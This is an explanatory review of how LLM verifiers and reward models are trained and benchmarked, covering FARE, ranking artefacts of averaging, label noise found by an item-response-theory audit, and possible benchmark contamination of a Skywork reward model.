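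### FARE's five task forms

Xu and colleagues trained two verifiers, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of task: pairwise comparison, step-level evaluation, verification with a reference answer, verification without one, and single ratings from 1 to 5.

For each training example, the model wrote four verdicts, usually with a critique. The researchers kept one verdict that matched the label, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process with new examples. About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets, and the researchers made the rest by grading models' answers against known answers or by putting errors into correct software calls.

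The main tests are seven benchmarks, nearly all with checkable answers. The table compares FARE-20B with its base model, gpt-oss-20B, and with GPT-5.

| Benchmark | What the verifier does | Chance | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Compares pairs in both orders | 25% | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | Compares pairs in both orders | 25% | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
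| When2Call | Compares pairs in both orders | 25% | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| PPE, correctness half | Compares pairs in one order | 50% | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | Compares pairs in one order | 50% | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| ProcessBench | Finds the first wrong step | Low | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Compares an answer with a reference | 50% | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B improves on its starting model on every benchmark, but unevenly. Its largest gain is on When2Call, which tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. FARE's training data also includes preference pairs from the same source as When2Call, so its narrow win over GPT-5 there is weak evidence of general skill. It ties with GPT-5 on ProcessBench, which no longer separates strong verifiers well, and trails GPT-5 by 20 points on JudgeBench.

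None of the seven main benchmarks tests verification without a reference or the rating of single responses. Ratings appear only in an appendix, which reports how well verifiers' scores correlate with human ratings on two sets of chat responses. The average correlation is 0.63 for FARE-20B and 0.67 for GPT-4o, although FARE-20B beats GPT-4o on all seven main benchmarks. A suite with more subjective items could therefore have ranked GPT-4o above FARE-20B.

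The benefit of using FARE-20B also varies by task. When it chose among ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to MATH problems, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 50.8%, where perfect choices would have given 53.5%. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 41.8%, out of a possible 56.8%. In reinforcement learning, a model trained with rewards from FARE-20B scored 14.1% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with string matching.

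### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose two verifiers take one test of 900 pairs, each shown in one order, and another of 100 pairs, each shown in both orders.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test (chance 50%) | 80% | 70% | A |
| Second test (chance 25%) | 52% | 64% | B |
| Average over all items | 77.2% | 69.4% | A |
| Average of the two tests | 66% | 67% | B |
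| Average of the two tests, corrected for chance | 0.48 | 0.46 | A |

A has the higher average over items because 90% of them come from the first test, where it leads by 10 points. Weighting the two tests equally puts B ahead, because it leads by 12 points on the second. Correcting for chance puts A back ahead. The correction divides each lead by the gap between guessing and a perfect score, which is 50 points on the first test and 75 on the second, so A's lead becomes 0.20 and B's becomes 0.16.

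Correcting for chance removes an arbitrary effect of test format, but how to weight the tests is still a choice. For example, splitting the second test into two smaller ones would raise its weight in an average over tests from a half to two thirds. A developer who needs a verifier for only one of these tasks can ignore all three averages.

The weighting of benchmarks affected how FARE-8B was trained. Xu and colleagues trained it with different shares of examples that contain a bare verdict and no critique. To compare the shares, they averaged the results on the five pairwise benchmarks, then averaged that figure with the ProcessBench score, so ProcessBench counted as much as the other five together. A share of 40% scored 59.59 and a share of 70% scored 59.58, so they chose 40%. With equal weight for all six benchmarks, 70% would have scored higher, at 61.6 against 60.6.

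### What improves with more training

Averaging objective and subjective items can also hide progress. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They tracked the models' loss on 12 test sets. The loss for each pair is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gives the chosen response under the Bradley-Terry formula, so lower is better.

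| Kind of test | Examples | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: polished responses with errors, or off the topic | LLMBar, chat part of RM-Bench | Loss fell at all three sizes |
| Objective | Mathematics, programming, science questions | The 72B model improved throughout, the 7B model on a few sets and the 1.5B model on none |
| Subjective | Arena votes, expert annotations, GPT-4's preferences | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every size |

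Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains much of the subjective result. Early in training, the 72B model agreed with people on 82% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer and 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. Its accuracy on the second group then rose steadily. A model that relies less on length loses points wherever the labels favor longer answers. After a correction for style, the 72B model beat the 7B model on two of the three subjective sets, but more training data still didn't improve results, so style can't be the whole explanation.

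The choice of measure may contribute. When raters split 60–40 on an item, a model's average loss rises as its confidence in the majority's choice goes above 60%, even though the model still picks the same response. Loss on contested items can therefore rise because the model is overconfident, without its choices getting worse.

The contrast is smaller after further training. The researchers fine-tuned the 72B model on about 7,000 human comparisons, with and without StackExchange training first. The StackExchange training raised agreement with Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7%, and accuracy on PPE's mathematics pairs from 69.9% to 77.2%. Arena voters disagree with one another, which leaves less room for improvement on that test, so the gap between the two gains overstates the difference in how much the model learned.

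### Which verdicts a panel gets wrong

A similar error rate can mean different things on different benchmarks. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, took majority votes from panels of verifiers and tried to predict, without using the labels, which votes were wrong. Their risk score combines three signals:

- how close the panel is to an even split;
- how uncertain each verifier is, and how far its verdict departs from what the others' verdicts predict;
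- how much the verdicts change when the order of the answers or the instructions change.

They convert each signal to a percentile z, so that 1 is the riskiest, and combine the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

A single very high percentile raises the risk sharply. In one Arena pair, all the verifiers chose the same wrong answer, and the score flagged the pair because their verdicts were unusually sensitive to the change of order.

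| Benchmark | What the label records | Verifiers | Wrong votes, all items | Wrong votes, safest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Which answer a visitor preferred | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| LLMBar | Which response follows the instruction | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Which answer is correct | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval | Whether a response contains a hallucination | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |

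The panels did about equally badly on Arena and LLMBar, but for different reasons. Experts rarely disagree about LLMBar's pairs, so nearly all the wrong votes there are real mistakes. An Arena label records one visitor's preference, so some of the votes counted as wrong there probably match what most visitors would prefer.

Filtering by risk worked much better on MMLU and HaluEval than on Arena, as expected if many Arena errors come from differences in taste, since one can't tell from a panel's behavior which visitor cast the vote. But filtering also worked poorly on LLMBar, whose labels are much firmer. Verifiers that all favor polished answers can be consistent and unanimous even when they are wrong. The LLMBar figures are rough because each test used only 83 items, and the panels differ too much to compare their error rates directly.

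### Verdicts that do not follow the criteria

Benchmarks for chat models often give a verifier a list of criteria and ask for an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether the verdict follows from the criteria. They had four verifiers compare answers to the 500 Arena-Hard questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. They fitted the overall score o to the five criterion scores f:

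o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + error

Adding squares and products of the criterion scores to this formula explained only another 2–4% of the variation in the verdicts. That still left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5, 52–61% for QwQ-32B and 71–90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model distilled from R1. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the verifiers hardly distinguished, say, safety from style.

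Some of the variation that the formula leaves unexplained may not be noise. The verifiers were instructed to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question, but the formula uses the same weights for all questions. A verifier that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry would therefore look inconsistent even though it was following its instructions. The high correlations between criteria are more concerning, because they suggest that one general impression determines all five scores.

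Feuer and colleagues also object to the final ranking. After a Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into scores, the criteria explain 99.8% of the variation in the models' scores, which the researchers say hides the underlying uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty does disappear, because averaging over 500 questions cancels most random error. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every question, and a single score per model can't show that A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. A ranking can therefore be highly repeatable and still wrong. The study covers one benchmark and four verifiers, none of them a current frontier model.

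### Separate labels for each criterion

Human labels for each criterion can show where a verifier goes wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotator preferred different responses on different specific criteria, which a single label would hide.

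Ties make up 94.6% of the safety labels but only 13.8% of those for overall quality. Always giving the most common label for each language and criterion would be right 66.0% of the time. Of twelve verifiers, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 68.8%. But this baseline uses the test labels to find the most common one, and nine verifiers beat it on macro F1, which gives rare labels equal weight. The verifiers' main fault is that they declare ties too rarely. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models were right only 6% of the time because they nearly always picked a winner. This failure isn't visible in GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over all languages and criteria, which is 46.6%.

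The human labels also have inconsistencies. Annotators called 95.1% of the French pairs a tie on naturalness, but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. Both languages use translations of the same 20 or so instructions and responses from the same models, so at least part of this gap probably comes from the annotators' habits. Each pair has only one annotator, so there is no way to measure how often two would agree.

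A majority vote of the five best verifiers scored slightly lower on macro F1 than Gemini alone. The five agreed with each other more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On 8.9% of the judgments, all five gave the same verdict but disagreed with the annotator, who had called a tie in more than half of those cases.

Mikhailov and colleagues also had people read verifiers' explanations without the responses and say which verdict each supported. When the verifier's verdict differed from the human label, they chose the verifier's verdict for 87% of the explanations and the human label for 2%. Checking whether an explanation supports its verdict would therefore catch very few of these errors.

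## An audit of the reference labels

Seo and colleagues found wrong labels in fact-checking data by reading the items that strong models disputed. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks using only the pattern of models' answers.

The audit used results from 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items. Four of the benchmarks are for verifiers: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (without Ties), RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The others are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K. Land also co-wrote *RewardBench 2*, so part of the audit covers his own work.

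### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It starts from a table of who answered which question correctly, and estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' properties together. Here the test-takers are models, and a "correct" answer is one that matches the reference label. Each model gets one number and each item gets four:

- Ability (θ) is how well the model does overall, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
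- Difficulty (b) is the ability at which the chance of a match is halfway between the item's floor and its ceiling.
- Discrimination (a) is how sharply that chance changes around the halfway point.
- The floor (c) is the chance of a match for a very weak model. Guessing among four options gives 25%.
- The ceiling (d) is the chance of a match for an arbitrarily strong model. In human testing, it allows for careless slips.

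The formula that connects them is

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a four-option question with a difficulty of 0.5, a discrimination of 2, a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 1, a model with an ability of −1 has a 29% chance of matching the label. The chance rises to 63% at an ability of 0.5 and to 96% at an ability of 2.

This rising curve is what a correct label should produce. If the label is wrong, better models should match it less often.

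### An invented item with a wrong label

Suppose a user asks how many days February will have in 2100. The chosen response says 29, because 4 divides 2100. The rejected response says 28, because a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. The rejected response is right, so the label is wrong. Weak models often fall for the simpler rule, and strong models rarely do. With 100 models in four groups of 25, the numbers might look like this:

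| Group | Models that match the label | Predicted, ceiling of 0 | Predicted, ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 14 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| Second | 11 | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| Third | 4 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Strongest | 1 | 0.7 | 7.5 |

A curve with a ceiling of 1 can't fall, so the best it can do is stay flat at 30%. A curve with a ceiling of 0 falls as ability rises and fits the data closely. Land and Bikel measure the difference with the log-likelihood ℓ, the average logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the models' actual answers:

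Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling of 0) − ℓ(ceiling of 1)

In this example, Δℓ is −0.495 − (−0.611), or about 0.12. This is an average per model, so over all 100 models the falling curve makes the observed answers about 100,000 times as likely as the flat one does. The audit flags any item with Δℓ above zero.

Forcing the ceiling to 0 and then to 1 is less simple than estimating it and flagging items where it is low, but it avoids relying on an estimate that can be misleading. One wrongly labeled item in RewardBench 2 got an estimated ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models clearly matched its label less often than weaker ones.

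Bad labels could also distort the ability scale, so the researchers estimated ability from 16,300 items on which models with better overall scores tended to do better. They kept those estimates fixed when fitting individual items.

The researchers left out 1,822 items, mostly because every general-purpose model gave the same answer. On 27 of these, every such model rejected the label. In their notes, the researchers described 22 of the 27 labels as wrong and 5 as subjective, so the indicator could not flag some of the worst labels.

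### How often the flags were right

To check the flags, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read each item with other models' arguments for and against its label, then class the label as correct, wrong or subjective (both responses were acceptable). Leaving out the subjective items, GPT-5.4 classed 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels as wrong. It classed 81% of all 874 flagged labels as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

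More than 18,000 items had no flag, so that 3% is about 550 items. The indicator therefore missed roughly two in five of the labels that GPT-5.4 judged wrong or subjective.

The method works largely because strong models tend to reject bad labels. When items were ranked by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label, 91.5% of the top 200 labels were wrong, compared with 95% for the full method. A benchmark maintainer could therefore get most of the benefit without fitting 80,000 parameters.

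An obvious weakness is that the indicator finds labels that strong models reject, and GPT-5.4, another strong model, then decides whether they were right. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors that strong models share. If they all overrate long answers, they will reject a correct label on a short answer, and GPT-5.4 will agree with them.

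The ability scale has a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the general abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. A flag may then mean that large models disagree with a label, which isn't quite the same as good judges disagreeing with it.

The indicator flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond labels, although Land and Bikel counted all the dataset's labels as correct because experts had validated the answers. On the flagged questions, weak models seem to guess while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option, which also produces a falling curve. Land and Bikel recommend using flags to choose which items to review, not to relabel them automatically. They read every item with a Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except those from GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted labels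 they considered subjective.

An earlier audit, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), relied more on people. It looked for questions that models tended to get wrong when they did well on others, and had reviewers, many of them experts, check the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. At best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50, or 84%. The benchmarks and methods differ from Land and Bikel's, but this result is a reason to expect human reviewers to confirm fewer than 95% of their top 200. The paper also found that more varied models gave better results, and it recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

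### Flagged rates by source of the label

| Items | Source of the label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | Planted errors, checked by people | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | Program check | 21% |
| RM-Bench, easy chat | Planted errors, checked by people | 15% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Answer key of MMLU-Pro | 14% |
| RM-Bench, normal chat | Planted errors, checked by people | 13% |
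| RewardBench, Chat | Existing preferences, filtered by hand | 13% |
| RM-Bench, programming | Unit tests | 10–12% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | Agreement of two language models | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | How the response was made | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts | 4% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | Answer key | 1–3% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | Unit tests and human step labels | Under 1% |
| Multiple-choice MATH and GSM8K | Answer key | Under 1% |

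The percentages cover only the items the researchers kept, so the rates for whole benchmarks are usually a little lower. About two thirds of all flags are in RM-Bench. It makes nine comparisons from each prompt, so one bad original pair can produce several flagged items.

Program checks are supposed to give objective labels, but their labels have some of the highest flag rates in the table. The 21% for precise instruction following needs caution because it is only 23 of 112 items, and some of those 23 labels are right. In those cases, the chosen response followed the constraint best, but strong models preferred a more fluent response that followed it less well. A program usually counts sentences more reliably than a language model does, so a flag is weaker evidence of a wrong label here than elsewhere.

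RewardBench's Reasoning category also uses unit tests, but has almost no flags. One plausible reason is that each of its code pairs has a known correct program and a buggy version of it. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both programs, and the one labeled correct only had to pass the tests.

A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are good, either. Truong and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are ambiguous or have a wrong key. That would be about 65 of the 1,317 questions in this audit, but only five were flagged. The multiple-choice format may make some ambiguous questions clear by offering only one of the reasonable answers. Models may also have memorized GSM8K's published answers, including the wrong ones, and an item looks normal if the strongest models repeat its wrong answer.

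### Labels that follow a rule but miss its purpose

Land and Bikel found that the most common cause of bad labels is a construction rule that picks a response for the wrong reason. In one of RM-Bench's hard chat items, a user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response is a single sentence that restates the task, because RM-Bench's shortening removed everything useful. The rejected response contains a working program.

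A verifier that scores badly on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons may be biased toward long answers, or it may be rightly rejecting empty answers. Only the hard comparisons pair a concise chosen response with a longer rejected one. Among the easy and normal comparisons, 13–15% were flagged, so the length mismatch probably accounts for about half of the 32%.

RewardBench's Chat Hard category has a different version of the problem. In one example, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The chosen response gives vague advice, such as using a smooth surface. The rejected response was written for a similar question, apparently about warping, but its advice on glue, bed temperature and leveling also solves the user's problem. The label favors the worse answer because it depends only on which question each response was written for.

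Programs can also prove that a response fails. One RewardBench 2 prompt requires at least ten different palindromes of five letters or more. Land and Bikel count seven in the chosen response and eight in the best rejected one, so neither should pass. They exclude "Rottor" as a misspelling, but a program might count it because it reads the same backwards. GPT-5.4 accepted the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

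In one RM-Bench programming item, a JavaScript function must return the number of even palindromes and the number of odd palindromes. The chosen program passed the unit tests even though it ends with "return (evenCount, oddCount)", which in JavaScript returns only the second number. The rejected program returns both.

### Errors copied from older datasets

Some labels were already wrong when the benchmark builders took them over. In one JudgeBench question, a hawk drops its prey, and the task is to find the length of the prey's path along a given parabola. The textbook answer is 209.1 meters. The question reached JudgeBench through MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that a language model had expanded to as many as ten options. During that conversion, the key became 198.7 meters, although 209.1 was still among the options, and JudgeBench inherited the wrong key. The chosen response gives 198.7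 meters and the rejected one gives 202.7, so both are wrong. JudgeBench's second check was for answers that a program had misread, which doesn't help when the key is wrong.

Adding answer options can also make a sound question ambiguous. Another JudgeBench question asks how viruses most commonly kill cells. In the source dataset, the only defensible option was the keyed answer, that viruses trigger the cell's self-destruction. The expanded version adds the option that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, which is also defensible because textbooks cite it about equally often.

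GSM8K includes an even simpler mistake. One question asks how many apples two neighbors eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The stored answer is 150, but the right answer is 240, which isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version.

### Items with no single best answer

In other items, both the label and the alternative are defensible. JudgeBench includes a question about the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The chosen response gives a complex number, and the rejected one says the mean is undefined, which is the usual convention for real numbers. In a multiple-choice question from MATH, two options are the same answer and differ only by a space in the source code.

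Land and Bikel argue that such items can still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but not for testing. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) supports the claim about training. It randomly swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a preference dataset. Halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses required swapping about 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for another. In a test, every verifier that judges a mislabeled item correctly loses a point, and every verifier that shares the mistake gains one. Adding more items doesn't remove this effect if the mistakes follow a pattern.

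### A reward model that agreed with the flagged labels

One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did share the mistakes. It leads the 2025 RewardBench 2 ranking, yet it agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the four verifier benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. There was no similar gap on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

A 40-point advantage on flagged items could change a ranking. These items carry about 9.5% of the weight in RewardBench 2's final score, so the advantage would add almost four points, and the model leads the next verifier by two. The estimate is rough because the 78% pools four benchmarks and the next verifier may differ from the average peer.

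An earlier Skywork dataset gives some reason to suspect contamination. Nathan Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, found RewardBench prompts in that dataset, including 233 matches in the mathematics subset and about 50 in each of six programming languages. Some may be coincidences, because a shared run of seven words was enough for a match. The matching prompts were synthetic data that Llama 3.1 had generated from an empty prompt. Lambert's best guess is that Meta had trained the model on some of the same text, in which case the overlap could have arisen without anyone copying the benchmark on purpose.

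Skywork has not released the training data for its second generation of reward models, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* says only that the preference pairs came from more than 40 public sources. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, therefore used an indirect test. JudgeBench's knowledge questions tell the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times. Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which response is right. One Skywork model's score fell by 13.6 points, while those of four others fell by about 5. This suggests that the first model had learned something specific to the JudgeBench format, although with 154 questions the extra drop is only about 14 verdicts.

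It is unclear whether Wang's result applies to the model in the audit. The model that fell by 13.6 points was an experimental version, trained on the standard 26 million pairs plus others whose labels Skywork had flipped. The standard version fell by only 4.6 points. Land and Bikel use the standard version's name but say the model was trained on 40 million pairs. If they tested the standard version, Wang's test gives no extra reason to suspect it.

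The training pairs can't be the whole explanation either. Skywork trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on the same 26 million pairs. That model scored 70.1 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, while the Llama version scored 86.5. The Llama model may have seen related material before Skywork began, or it may have been a better starting point.

Some of the agreement could also arise without the model having seen the labels. Many flagged labels in RM-Bench favor a short response without a planted error over a long one that contains the error. A reward model that puts correctness strictly ahead of detail will agree with those labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* presents resistance to stylistic bias as one of the model's strengths.

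*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes leaks of the test items from training on material with the same pattern. Keeping a test set private prevents only the leaks. A reward model trained on pairs built with RM-Bench's recipe could learn the recipe's mistakes without being trained on RM-Bench itself. Angulo and colleagues want developers to report what they know about contamination with each score, and they accept "unknown" as an answer, which is the accurate one for this model.

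Splitting the flagged labels by cause would narrow the possible reasons a reward model agrees with them. A model may agree with some because it learned from other data to prefer short answers or literal compliance. That preference wouldn't teach it one-off errors, such as the 198.7 meters given for the distance the hawk's prey travels, so high agreement with those would be much stronger evidence that the model had seen the items or their sources.
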